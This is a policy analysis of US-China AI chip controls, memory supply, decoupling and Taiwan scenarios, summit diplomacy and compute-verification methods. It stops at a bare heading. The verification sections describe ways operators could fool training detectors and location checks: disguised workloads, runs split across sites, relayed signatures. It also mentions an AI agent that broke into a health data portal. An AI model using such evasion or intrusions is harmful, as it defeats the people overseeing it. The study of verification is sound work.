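Export controls explain why Singtel needs a licence and Digital Realty doesn't, but they don't explain why a buyer in an unrestricted country has to wait for AI hardware. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and China held roughly a tenth. All other owners, including American companies such as SpaceX, held about a fifth.

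If anything, the controls on China leave slightly more chips for buyers in other countries, since ending them would add Chinese companies to the queue. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion this quarter without any Chinese data centre sales. Son In-jun of the Korean broker Eugene Investment & Securities told Korea JoongAng Daily that North American cloud companies could absorb much of what China doesn't get.

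The memory shortage reaches further, because phones, cars and computers all need memory. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If all of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia should make this year had the B300's 288 gigabytes, they would displace

5.9 million × 288 × 3 ≈ 5.1 billion gigabytes

of ordinary memory, enough for about 640 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. That is around half the number sold in a normal year. Some of Nvidia's chips carry less memory, but the sum also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips and the ordinary memory in AI servers. People in countries with no AI industry therefore pay for the data centre boom when they buy a phone.

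CXMT could ease the memory shortage by making ordinary memory, which should still take up more than 90% of its wafers at the end of this year. Its HBM would not help, because it goes into Chinese AI chips. When Chinese phone makers buy from CXMT, they leave more South Korean memory for other buyers, so even countries that buy no Chinese chips benefit.

Pressure to make more HBM could reduce CXMT's output of ordinary memory. If CXMT reaches the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the end of 2028, its ordinary output will fall unless it adds at least 70,000 wafers a month of total capacity. The controls worsen this tradeoff because, at reported yields of 25% for CXMT and 70% for SK hynix, each good stack from CXMT takes 2.8 times as many wafers as one China might have bought from South Korea. The waste is small while CXMT devotes so few wafers to HBM. The MATCH Act would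 affect other countries more if it kept CXMT from expanding, because that would also limit its output of ordinary memory.

### Governments between the two

In 2024 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered his country as the world's most neutral and non-aligned place to make chips, but Malaysia has now agreed to follow US rules on American AI chips. "We will comply," the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the November rules, and Malaysia has promised to tell data centres not to serve the companies that Washington has just blacklisted. Johari has also told operators that "other chips are fine", which seems to leave room for Chinese ones.

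Wong says Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them or that break its own laws. In practice, Singapore gives American inspectors much of what they want without accepting that American law applies there. It has more freedom to choose its software. In November 2025 AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were built on American models.

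Running Chinese models on American chips suits these governments, and Washington hasn't made them give up either. Huawei's chip shortage helps, because Huawei has made them few real offers of Ascend chips that they would have to refuse. If Chinese memory output grows enough for Huawei to export Ascend chips in large numbers around 2028, BIS could start to count a country's Ascend data centres against it when reviewing licences for Nvidia chips.

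## What would a complete split look like, and what would it cost?

American and Chinese AI hardware has already separated in some areas and hardly at all in others. The split is nearly complete for the best chips, because Washington won't license Nvidia's Blackwells for China and Beijing has turned away most of the weaker H200s. Each government has also begun to remove the other country's products from its own purchases, Beijing with AI chips for state-funded data centres and the Pentagon with rare-earth magnets.

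Software is separating more slowly. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for at least a few more years whenever they could get them. The November rule on remote access leaves them fewer Western chips to choose from. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

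Below the frontier, the American and Chinese chip industries still need each other. Chinese plants make about half the world's printed circuit boards, which carry the chips in almost every electronic device. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned in *Chained to China* (2025) that losing them would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. American chipmakers also get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026). China, in turn, imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Huawei is still using up its stock of Korean memory. Neither country could cut all these ties soon, and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington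 think tank, calls self-sufficiency for the US chip industry "not realistic" in *No Gas, No Chips* (2026).

### Four scenarios

| | Managed trade | Controls with large leaks | Two separate supplies | Sudden rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sales to China | H200s and rentals, under licence | Few | None | None |
| Leakage | Small | Large | Small | Stops |
| Chinese output | As much as memory allows | The same, plus chips with smuggled memory | Depends on imported machines | Falls at first |
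| Main supplier of other countries | American firms | American firms | American firms; later Huawei in some markets | Almost nobody, for months |
| China's compute (H100e) | 7.5 million at end of 2027 | 8.8 million at end of 2027 | 4.4–4.6 million at end of 2027 | 3.5 million if it came now |

The estimates of China's compute start from the Institute for Progress's forecast of 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, which predates the November rule and so assumes large leaks. The tight and managed cases also use *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China. It estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese firms can use. With strict enforcement, that ratio would be 12 in 2027, instead of 6. If the American total stayed the same, China's would halve, to 4.4 million H100e.

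Adding up the separate channels gives nearly the same answer. China should have about 3.1 million H100e of non-American chips by then, and it already holds about 1.5 million in American chips that it bought or smuggled. The sum is 4.6 million, the same as China's total today. A year of Chinese production would therefore do little more than replace the lost rentals.

#### Managed trade

This would take a deal between Trump and Xi that officials on both sides then carried out. In Rhodium Group's version, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies, and both governments' back doors close. The American lead would peak at 7 times in 2027, which implies about

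8.8 × 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.5 million H100e

for China. By 2030 it would fall to 5 times, or to 3 if China also expanded its own chip production successfully.

Early signs of cooperation would be American licences for existing rentals before the 17 February deadline, new H200 shipments from Nvidia, and Chinese permission to import the chips waiting in Hong Kong. So far the signs are poor. Miller notes in *The chip war’s next battleground* that Trump and Xi left Shenzhen without extending their truce.

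#### Controls with large leaks

Leaks could continue on the old scale if BIS enforced the November rule weakly or if intermediaries moved between countries faster than BIS updated the rule's list of countries. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

Smuggled memory could matter as much as smuggled chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China could supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. But Nvidia should be making nearly 100 million H100e a year by then, so Huawei would be making about 11 million, more than the Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have in total in 2027. Smuggling on that scale looks unlikely, but compute equal to even a small share of Nvidia's output would be a lot for China.

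The best sign of large leaks would be a fall in the price of smuggled chips, unless Chinese demand also fell. Another sign would be a jump in server exports to a country not named in the rule.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between managed trade and strict enforcement, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers gain and lose influence in the White House. That seems right. Such a policy would probably leave China with between 4.4 and 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027.

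#### Two separate supplies

For a complete split in peacetime, Washington would have to sustain enforcement of its rules on renting and smuggling chips, stop licensing H200 sales to China, and probably adopt the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines. Beijing would also have to keep American chips out, as it is already doing.

In a complete split, China's own production would matter most. Rhodium Group's ratio for 2030 is 17 if Chinese output grows slowly and 5 if it grows quickly. That difference is larger than any effect BIS could have through rules on rentals, and how fast output grows depends a lot on chipmaking machines. Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, argue in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that China's several hundred DUV machines can already print millions of high-end logic dies a year. Nick Brown, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told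 ChinaTalk that if machine imports continue at the recent rate, China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Memory constraints make that hard to believe for the next few years, but less so by the mid-2030s.

Most other countries would keep buying American chips until Huawei had spare Ascend chips to export. Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that the United States can't match China's scale alone, and that allies need a shared market in key products that excludes China so that their firms can afford to invest. Such a bloc would be good evidence of a lasting split, as would bulk exports of Ascend chips or a series of leading Chinese models trained only on Chinese hardware.

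A complete split would hurt small Chinese labs first. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips and profits from other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have to keep releasing models to raise money. An investor in Shanghai told the Hindustan Times that engineers might follow the computing power abroad.

#### Sudden rupture

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would cut off both countries from Taiwan's chips. Chinese firms would lose the roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents they rent abroad and keep the 3.5 million inside China.

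American firms would keep what they own, upwards of 30 million H100e by ChinaTalk's count, but would get few new chips. Even chips made in America go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. If Chinese factories kept making 1.1 million H100e a year and the United States added none, the American lead would shrink over twelve months from

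30 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 8.6 times

to

30 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 6.5 times.

That would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Chinese factories would also struggle to keep up this year's pace because they would lose foreign parts and servicing.

An attack or blockade might come with little warning. Chinese forces already exercise often near Taiwan, which could hide preparations. A blockade might begin with a new Chinese customs authority that claims the right to inspect ships bound for the island. Bloomberg Economics (2026) considers both a total blockade and a war unlikely for now.

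### What the models measure

Epoch AI's *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (Daniel Carey, October 2026) estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and models both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling.

The method is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a carmaker spends 5 cents of each dollar of sales on chips and 20 cents on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend 10 cents of each dollar on chips. A dollar of cars then contains

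0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.07,

or 7 cents' worth of chips. Real supply chains go much further back. Economists therefore put every industry's purchases per dollar of output into a matrix A, and calculate

total output = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand,

where I is the identity matrix. This adds up the purchases at every stage, including those of suppliers' suppliers. Many older tables lumped chips together with computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer tables that separate them.

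The method has several weaknesses. It measures chips by price, so a diode that costs a few cents hardly counts, although a shortage of such parts stopped Honda's plant in Mexico last year. It assumes that every industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, with no stockpiles or substitutes. Because the tables lag by years, they miss most of the AI boom and probably understate how much the American economy now depends on chips. They also cover all chips, so the 2.7 reflects factories that make phones, cars and appliances more than it reflects AI. China assembles much of the world's electronics, so some of the exposure attributed to it belongs to its foreign customers.

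#### Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics estimated the lost output from a similar exposure. It assumed that a factory's output falls in proportion to its shortage of chips. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. In a blockade, output of phones and similar products would therefore fall by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%.

Bloomberg Economics then added trade and financial shocks. It used tariffs to represent sanctions, set at 50% between the United States and China in a blockade, and assumed that trade between them stops in a war. When an industry faced both lost exports and missing chips, Bloomberg counted only the larger loss. It also assumed that market volatility would jump about as much in a war as it did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and less in a blockade.

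| Scenario | World GDP, first year | United States | China | China's loss ÷ US loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | 1.7 |
| Year-long blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | 2.8 |
| Higher tensions, no crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | 3 |

The ratio for a blockade is very close to Epoch AI's 2.7. Both estimates rely on input-output tables, so their agreement is only modest support. In a war the ratio falls to 1.7, mainly because Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would stop exporting its own older chips. Chinese manufacturers would then be short of 30% of their chips, while output elsewhere would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other sectors that use chips.

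These numbers could be too low for the United States, because they leave out a Chinese ban on minerals and magnets, and AI shares could crash harder than the model assumes. They could also be too high, because stockpiles could reduce the losses and the crisis could be shorter than the full year the model assumes. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to end much sooner.

Other estimates vary widely. A 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwanese chips stopped coming, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. That is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' figure for a blockade. A 2023 working paper for the US International Trade Commission found that a major disruption would raise US logic chip prices by 59%, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think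 tank. The estimates differ mostly in whether a missing chip stops production or only makes it more expensive.

#### A split without a war

A peaceful split would cost far less. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a full decoupling from China. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. Long wrote the report for ITIF, which wants the controls kept to a minimum.

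ITIF assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign rivals can take over the American sales. That assumption is already wrong for AI chips. The estimate also seems to allow little for shortages. $77 billion is less than two months of Nvidia's sales at the current rate. The loss would hurt more after the shortage ends, when American firms could not replace Chinese customers as easily.

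Older estimates predate the 2022 export controls and the AI boom, so they are mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that the American chip industry would lose $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs if all its sales to China ended, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated those figures the next year. In 2021, BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that self-sufficient supply chains in every region would need at least $1 trillion of upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%.

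### Does shared dependence on TSMC keep the peace?

Many Taiwanese believe that China won't attack the chip factories it needs, and call this their "silicon shield". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use America's own dependence on Taiwan to argue for stability, both at home and with Beijing. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could deter the next war. It might, partly because China could capture TSMC's fabs but not the foreign engineers, parts and software that keep them running.

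Others worry that the controls instead weaken the shield. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, suggests that if China learns to do without Taiwan's chips while the United States still needs them, Chinese leaders may see war as more damaging to America than to themselves. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar point about how quickly each country stops depending on Taiwan.

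China still depends on TSMC, though not mainly for AI. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor buy phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and TSMC makes most of those chips. Huawei is less exposed. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would cost China 8.9% of its GDP, which suggests that the controls have done little to reduce this dependence so far.

Whether the cost would deter Beijing is much harder to judge. Bloomberg Economics thinks Chinese leaders might attack despite the risks if they believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. The shield probably helps deter a war of choice but would be weak in that situation. American intelligence agencies currently judge that Chinese leaders do not plan to invade in 2027.

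RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that the countries best able to withstand a loss of Taiwan's chips have the upper hand in strategic competition. In a RAND exercise, American officials and companies responding to a disruption found no good short-term options. RAND adds that if the United States and its allies could withstand the loss better than China, that might be a powerful deterrent. By Bloomberg Economics' figures, the United States would do better than China in a war, but its allies would not. South Korea would lose 23% of GDP, Japan 14.7%, and the European Union about as much as China. Beijing could hope that those countries would press Washington to settle.

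### What would a larger lead in compute buy?

Supporters of tight controls want the United States to keep its lead partly because it would give them more time. Brown told ChinaTalk that cutting off DUV machines could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s and leave more time to deal with the consequences of powerful AI. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also treats compute as decisive. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many others who favour tight controls think the United States has a limited window before AI systems can build their own successors. If the danger justifies speed limits on frontier development, America can accept them only if China slows down too.

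Huang and his allies reply that self-improving AI is another step in the normal course of development. There is also a risk that each side races because it sees the other racing. If Beijing believed that Washington meant to use a short window to win a lasting lead, it would have a strong reason to hurry.

The rough formula that links compute to model quality gives an idea of how much time is at stake. Under strict enforcement instead of managed trade, Rhodium Group's ratio for 2030 is 17 instead of 5 if Chinese output grows slowly, and 5 instead of 3 if it grows quickly. The extra lead would be

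6.5 × log₄(17 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.7 months

in the slow case and

6.5 × log₄(5 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 months

in the fast one. The formula comes from a period when people did most AI research, and a few months could count for much more if AI systems did it.

Extra time helps safety only if someone uses it. American labs compete with each other as well as with China, so a lead over Chinese labs would not by itself make any of them slow down. The argument for buying time therefore holds only if some rule or agreement also binds the American labs, whether or not China is a party to it.

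Taiwan is the other weak point, because the growth of the American lead depends on chips from TSMC. Jacobs reports that the plants now under construction would still give the United States only about 10% of the world's chip output in 2030. If Beijing came to see the lead as a threat to its survival, blockading Taiwan would be the quickest way to stop the lead from growing.

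## What could the two governments agree on, and could it be verified?

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific commitment on AI that American and Chinese leaders have made. Officials from the two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office.

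Neither government gave up much in the Lima statement, because neither had announced any plan to let software launch nuclear weapons. The statement also included no way for them to check on each other. An agreement to limit chips or training would need such checks, and most of the tools for them are still experimental or only proposed.

### What the summits of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi restarted the talks this year, but the two governments' accounts of their three summits differ on AI.

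| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Fact sheet omits AI; officials mention "guardrails" in interviews | Leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November; incident channel | "AI Dialogue", next round in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No readout in the following days; remarks in interviews | Coordinate on AI safety risks; keep AI under human control; nothing on chips |

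The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths. CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The Fudan analysis notes that this shifted the conversation from rivalry between the two states to a threat they share. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

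The White House and Chinese texts from September match on almost every point. The main difference is Trump's new name for the technology, "super intelligence", which appears in the White House version quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) but not in the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The leaders agreed less on what to do about AI. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China did too. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

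On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No public account of such an exchange had appeared by early December. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

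Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the commitment in any written statement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

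Human involvement is also hard to define. China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) relays a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. Humans made the decisions throughout, but they relied on a false report that software had helped to write.

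The Nvidia scandal has probably reduced the chance of safety talks. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Chinese officials see a fight inside the Trump administration and don't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires.

### Talks and a crisis channel

The two governments are closest to a working agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has compared it to the Cold War "red phone," which carried encrypted telegrams between Moscow and Washington from August 1963. It is unclear whether the new channel has opened. Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's president, said after the September summit that he understood it was already running, but in November The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described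 it as an agreement in principle.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If an American company's agent did that in China, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. A quick, believable warning from Washington might stop them from retaliating. China could explain its own companies' accidents in the same way.

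In return for warnings about the other's AI incidents, each government would have to admit failures at home, and the details might reveal what an unreleased model can do. It would also have to learn of those failures early enough to give a warning. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June, and the company apologised publicly on 28 September. Triolo therefore thinks each country first needs to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff to the work.

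The main objection to the channel is that neither government has to use it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that suspects a deliberate attack may also dismiss the other's explanation as a lie. But the channel doesn't require either side to limit its AI, so the two governments lose little if it fails. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

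The two governments also want different things from the wider talks. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the United Nations at the centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump rejects global regulation. In its commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), China Economic Net says the dialogue should cover risk assessment and responses to sudden dangers. It also argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone, which suggests Beijing could use safety talks to press its case on chips.

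### Chips in exchange for commitments

Trump told Fox News during the Shenzhen trip that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Washington could offer them sooner, or more H200s, in exchange for Chinese commitments. The two governments already discuss chips, minerals and AI through many of the same officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their trade negotiators talked about AI shortly before the September summit.

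Chinese companies would gain computing power, and the United States would gain revenue and perhaps a steadier supply of rare earths. The value of the Blackwell offer depends on its timing. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970, its first chip likely to approach Nvidia's B200, in late 2028. Two or three years from now, in late 2028 or late 2029, Beijing would therefore have less reason to make concessions for Blackwells, unless Huawei still couldn't make enough chips.

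China could offer commitments on supply or on use, and those on supply are easier to check. If Beijing promised a set tonnage of yttrium each month in return for a set number of chips, both governments could count the shipments and stop their own deliveries if the other fell short. It is much harder to check a commitment on use, such as keeping chips away from the military. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) calls verifying the use of chips inside China "structurally very difficult", and the H200 licences already have this problem.

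American opponents of an exchange argue that China would keep the chips even if it broke its promises. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and pull ahead. Delivering the chips in small batches would limit the loss but not remove it, since chips already delivered could run for years.

Chinese scholars have the opposite worry. The Fudan analysis argues that by accepting American testing and a payment to Washington on each sale, China would recognise American authority over the rules of the supply chain. It says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on a supply that Washington could cut off. It predicts phased technical talks on particular issues instead of one large deal. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s supports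 this reading. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for them, and China is unlikely to make large concessions for more of a chip it is reluctant to buy.

### Limits on large training runs

Neither government has proposed a joint limit on training, but researchers have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs and create an international body to verify compliance. In the Chinese television programme, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared the situation to the 1950s. He said the United States and the Soviet Union could work together then to prevent a nuclear war that neither wanted, and that no country now wants AI to take over.

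A mutual limit would give both countries some protection against a model that its makers can't control, and against a sudden lead by the other. A shared cap would bind American labs first because they have far more chips, so Washington would give up much of its advantage. Beijing would have to let foreigners check data centres whose size and ownership it now keeps largely secret.

The main objection to a limit on training compute is that one country could gain a lead by training in secret, and the other would notice too late. This risk grows as training methods improve. As labs learn to get the same result with less compute, the limit has to fall and a forbidden run becomes easier to hide. A limit is therefore of little use unless inspectors can find violations early.

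Inspectors need a definite quantity to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes two kinds of compute threshold, one on the total number of operations in a run and one on processing speed. To check the total, inspectors need records covering the whole run, which may last months. They can check speed just by counting connected chips, but a speed threshold also catches large clusters doing permitted work.

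### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Verification would probably begin with each government declaring its large AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit to compare the list with the chips installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they check each chip's unique identifier. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, so an inspector can send a random number and have the chip sign it. A cheat can easily copy a serial number onto another chip, but can't produce the right signature without the key.

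Inspectors also need to look for chips missing from the list. The same catalogue proposes power accounting, which compares the electricity that the declared chips should use with what the site actually draws. Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows how precise this has to be. By Epoch AI's estimates, it has 81,000 H100e and its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. If inspectors could measure the load only to within 10%, the unexplained part could be 17 megawatts, enough for

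17 × 81,000 ÷ 170 = 8,100 H100e.

At their theoretical top speed, 8,100 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five months. Estimates from satellite pictures have a margin of error larger than 8,100 chips, so a treaty would also need on-site meters.

Nuclear inspectors already do comparable work. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its visits with continuous surveillance, and the draft treaty uses this as a precedent. But AI inspectors would face an extra problem because a data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it may be fairly easy to confirm that a site can prevent chip theft, but much harder to confirm that it can prevent the theft of weights. For that reason, American labs would be slow to admit Chinese inspectors.

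Undeclared chips are the larger gap. Smugglers had brought the equivalent of perhaps 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and a full declaration would identify the companies that bought them. Those companies would want Washington to promise not to use the list against them. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which Chinese companies now buy in large numbers for AI.

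### What is a cluster computing?

If a treaty allowed companies to run models but not to train large ones, inspectors would have to tell the two apart without reading private data. Researchers are trying to do this from the chips' electrical behaviour. Training usually alternates between heavy arithmetic and communication in a regular cycle, while serving users produces a more irregular pattern.

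*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses readings Nvidia's management software always makes available, so it doesn't slow the chips. The researchers also tested it against operators who tried to fool it. The approach covers one of the six layers of verification in a 2025 RAND study, monitoring with features already built into the hardware. In an inspection, though, the suspected cheat would control the computer that supplies the readings.

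Measuring electricity from outside the chip avoids some of that problem, but it can also mislead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated five loads that train no model, and all five registered as training. One ran every step of training and then discarded the result, and another served users' requests in regular waves. When the chips didn't work in step with each other, two of the three detection rules recognised real training only 59% and 47% of the time.

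*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) proposes a different method, in which the operator declares what a chip is doing and the inspector compares the current it draws with recordings of that work. The inspector needs recordings only of the declared task, not of every possible kind of training. The paper tests this method and a published classifier, trained to resist evasion, on attempts to hide training beside declared work on the same chip. The classifier caught all three hidden runs but also flagged every stretch of declared prefill as training. It had been trained on recordings of different workloads, so the test doesn't show which method is better, but it does show how badly a detector can fail on work it hasn't seen.

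Even a much better detector could cause diplomatic trouble. If inspectors monitored 1,000 clusters and the test gave a false alarm for each cluster on 1% of days, they would get about ten false alarms a day. Two governments that distrust each other would have to investigate each one or start ignoring them.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because much of it consists of generating text, as serving users does. A rule that bans training but allows inference would leave a growing grey area between the two.

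The draft treaty would let its technical body limit how fast chips can exchange data. Small groups of chips could still run models for users, but the connections between groups would be too slow for an ordinary large training run. The 2022 American export rule relied on a similar idea. The treaty's limit would also hinder permitted work, because the largest models now need many connected chips to serve users efficiently. If the body still couldn't rule out prohibited work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

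A company could also cheat by splitting a run over several sites. Members of IST's working group thought that if a company could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, regulators might have to set the monitoring threshold ten times lower. Inspectors would then have to watch many universities and start-ups that pose no danger, and collect more usage data from them to find connections between accounts.

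### Locating a chip by signal delay

It is simpler to establish roughly where a chip is than what it is computing. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies. The server measures the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, the distance can't exceed half of what light could cover in that time. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

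300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. A regulator should still treat only the 1,500-kilometre limit as proven, because a cheat might send the signal part of the way by radio, which travels faster than light in fibre.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait. The Chinese mainland and Hainan are at least about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take more than 13 milliseconds to reply. A 10-millisecond reply therefore proves that the chip isn't on the mainland or Hainan. The Blackwell rack that turned up in Shanghai after Gigabyte had delivered it to a Malaysian customer was some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Its replies would have taken at least 25 milliseconds, so regular checks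 could have flagged it.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has left the country, because congestion, indirect cables or a deliberate pause can all add delay. Regulators can only treat it as a reason to investigate. Delays measured from several servers narrow down where the chip could be, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining them with past records of network speeds to find the most likely location.

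*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a field test that used a public network of 167 measuring points to place an older Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site. The test located a B200 to within 44 kilometres. IST describes early systems as accurate to a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but can be too coarse near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within 1 millisecond to prove that it was in Vietnam.

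A cheater could also keep the chip in Shanghai and have a computer in Johor answer for it. The computer would need the chip's key to give valid replies, so the method is only as secure as the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying chips by a fingerprint, and the field test also used one to tie each reply to a particular die. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device with stronger physical protection for the key. The device could measure its own position and report only that it was "in an allowable area". No company sells such a device for AI chips.

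#### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

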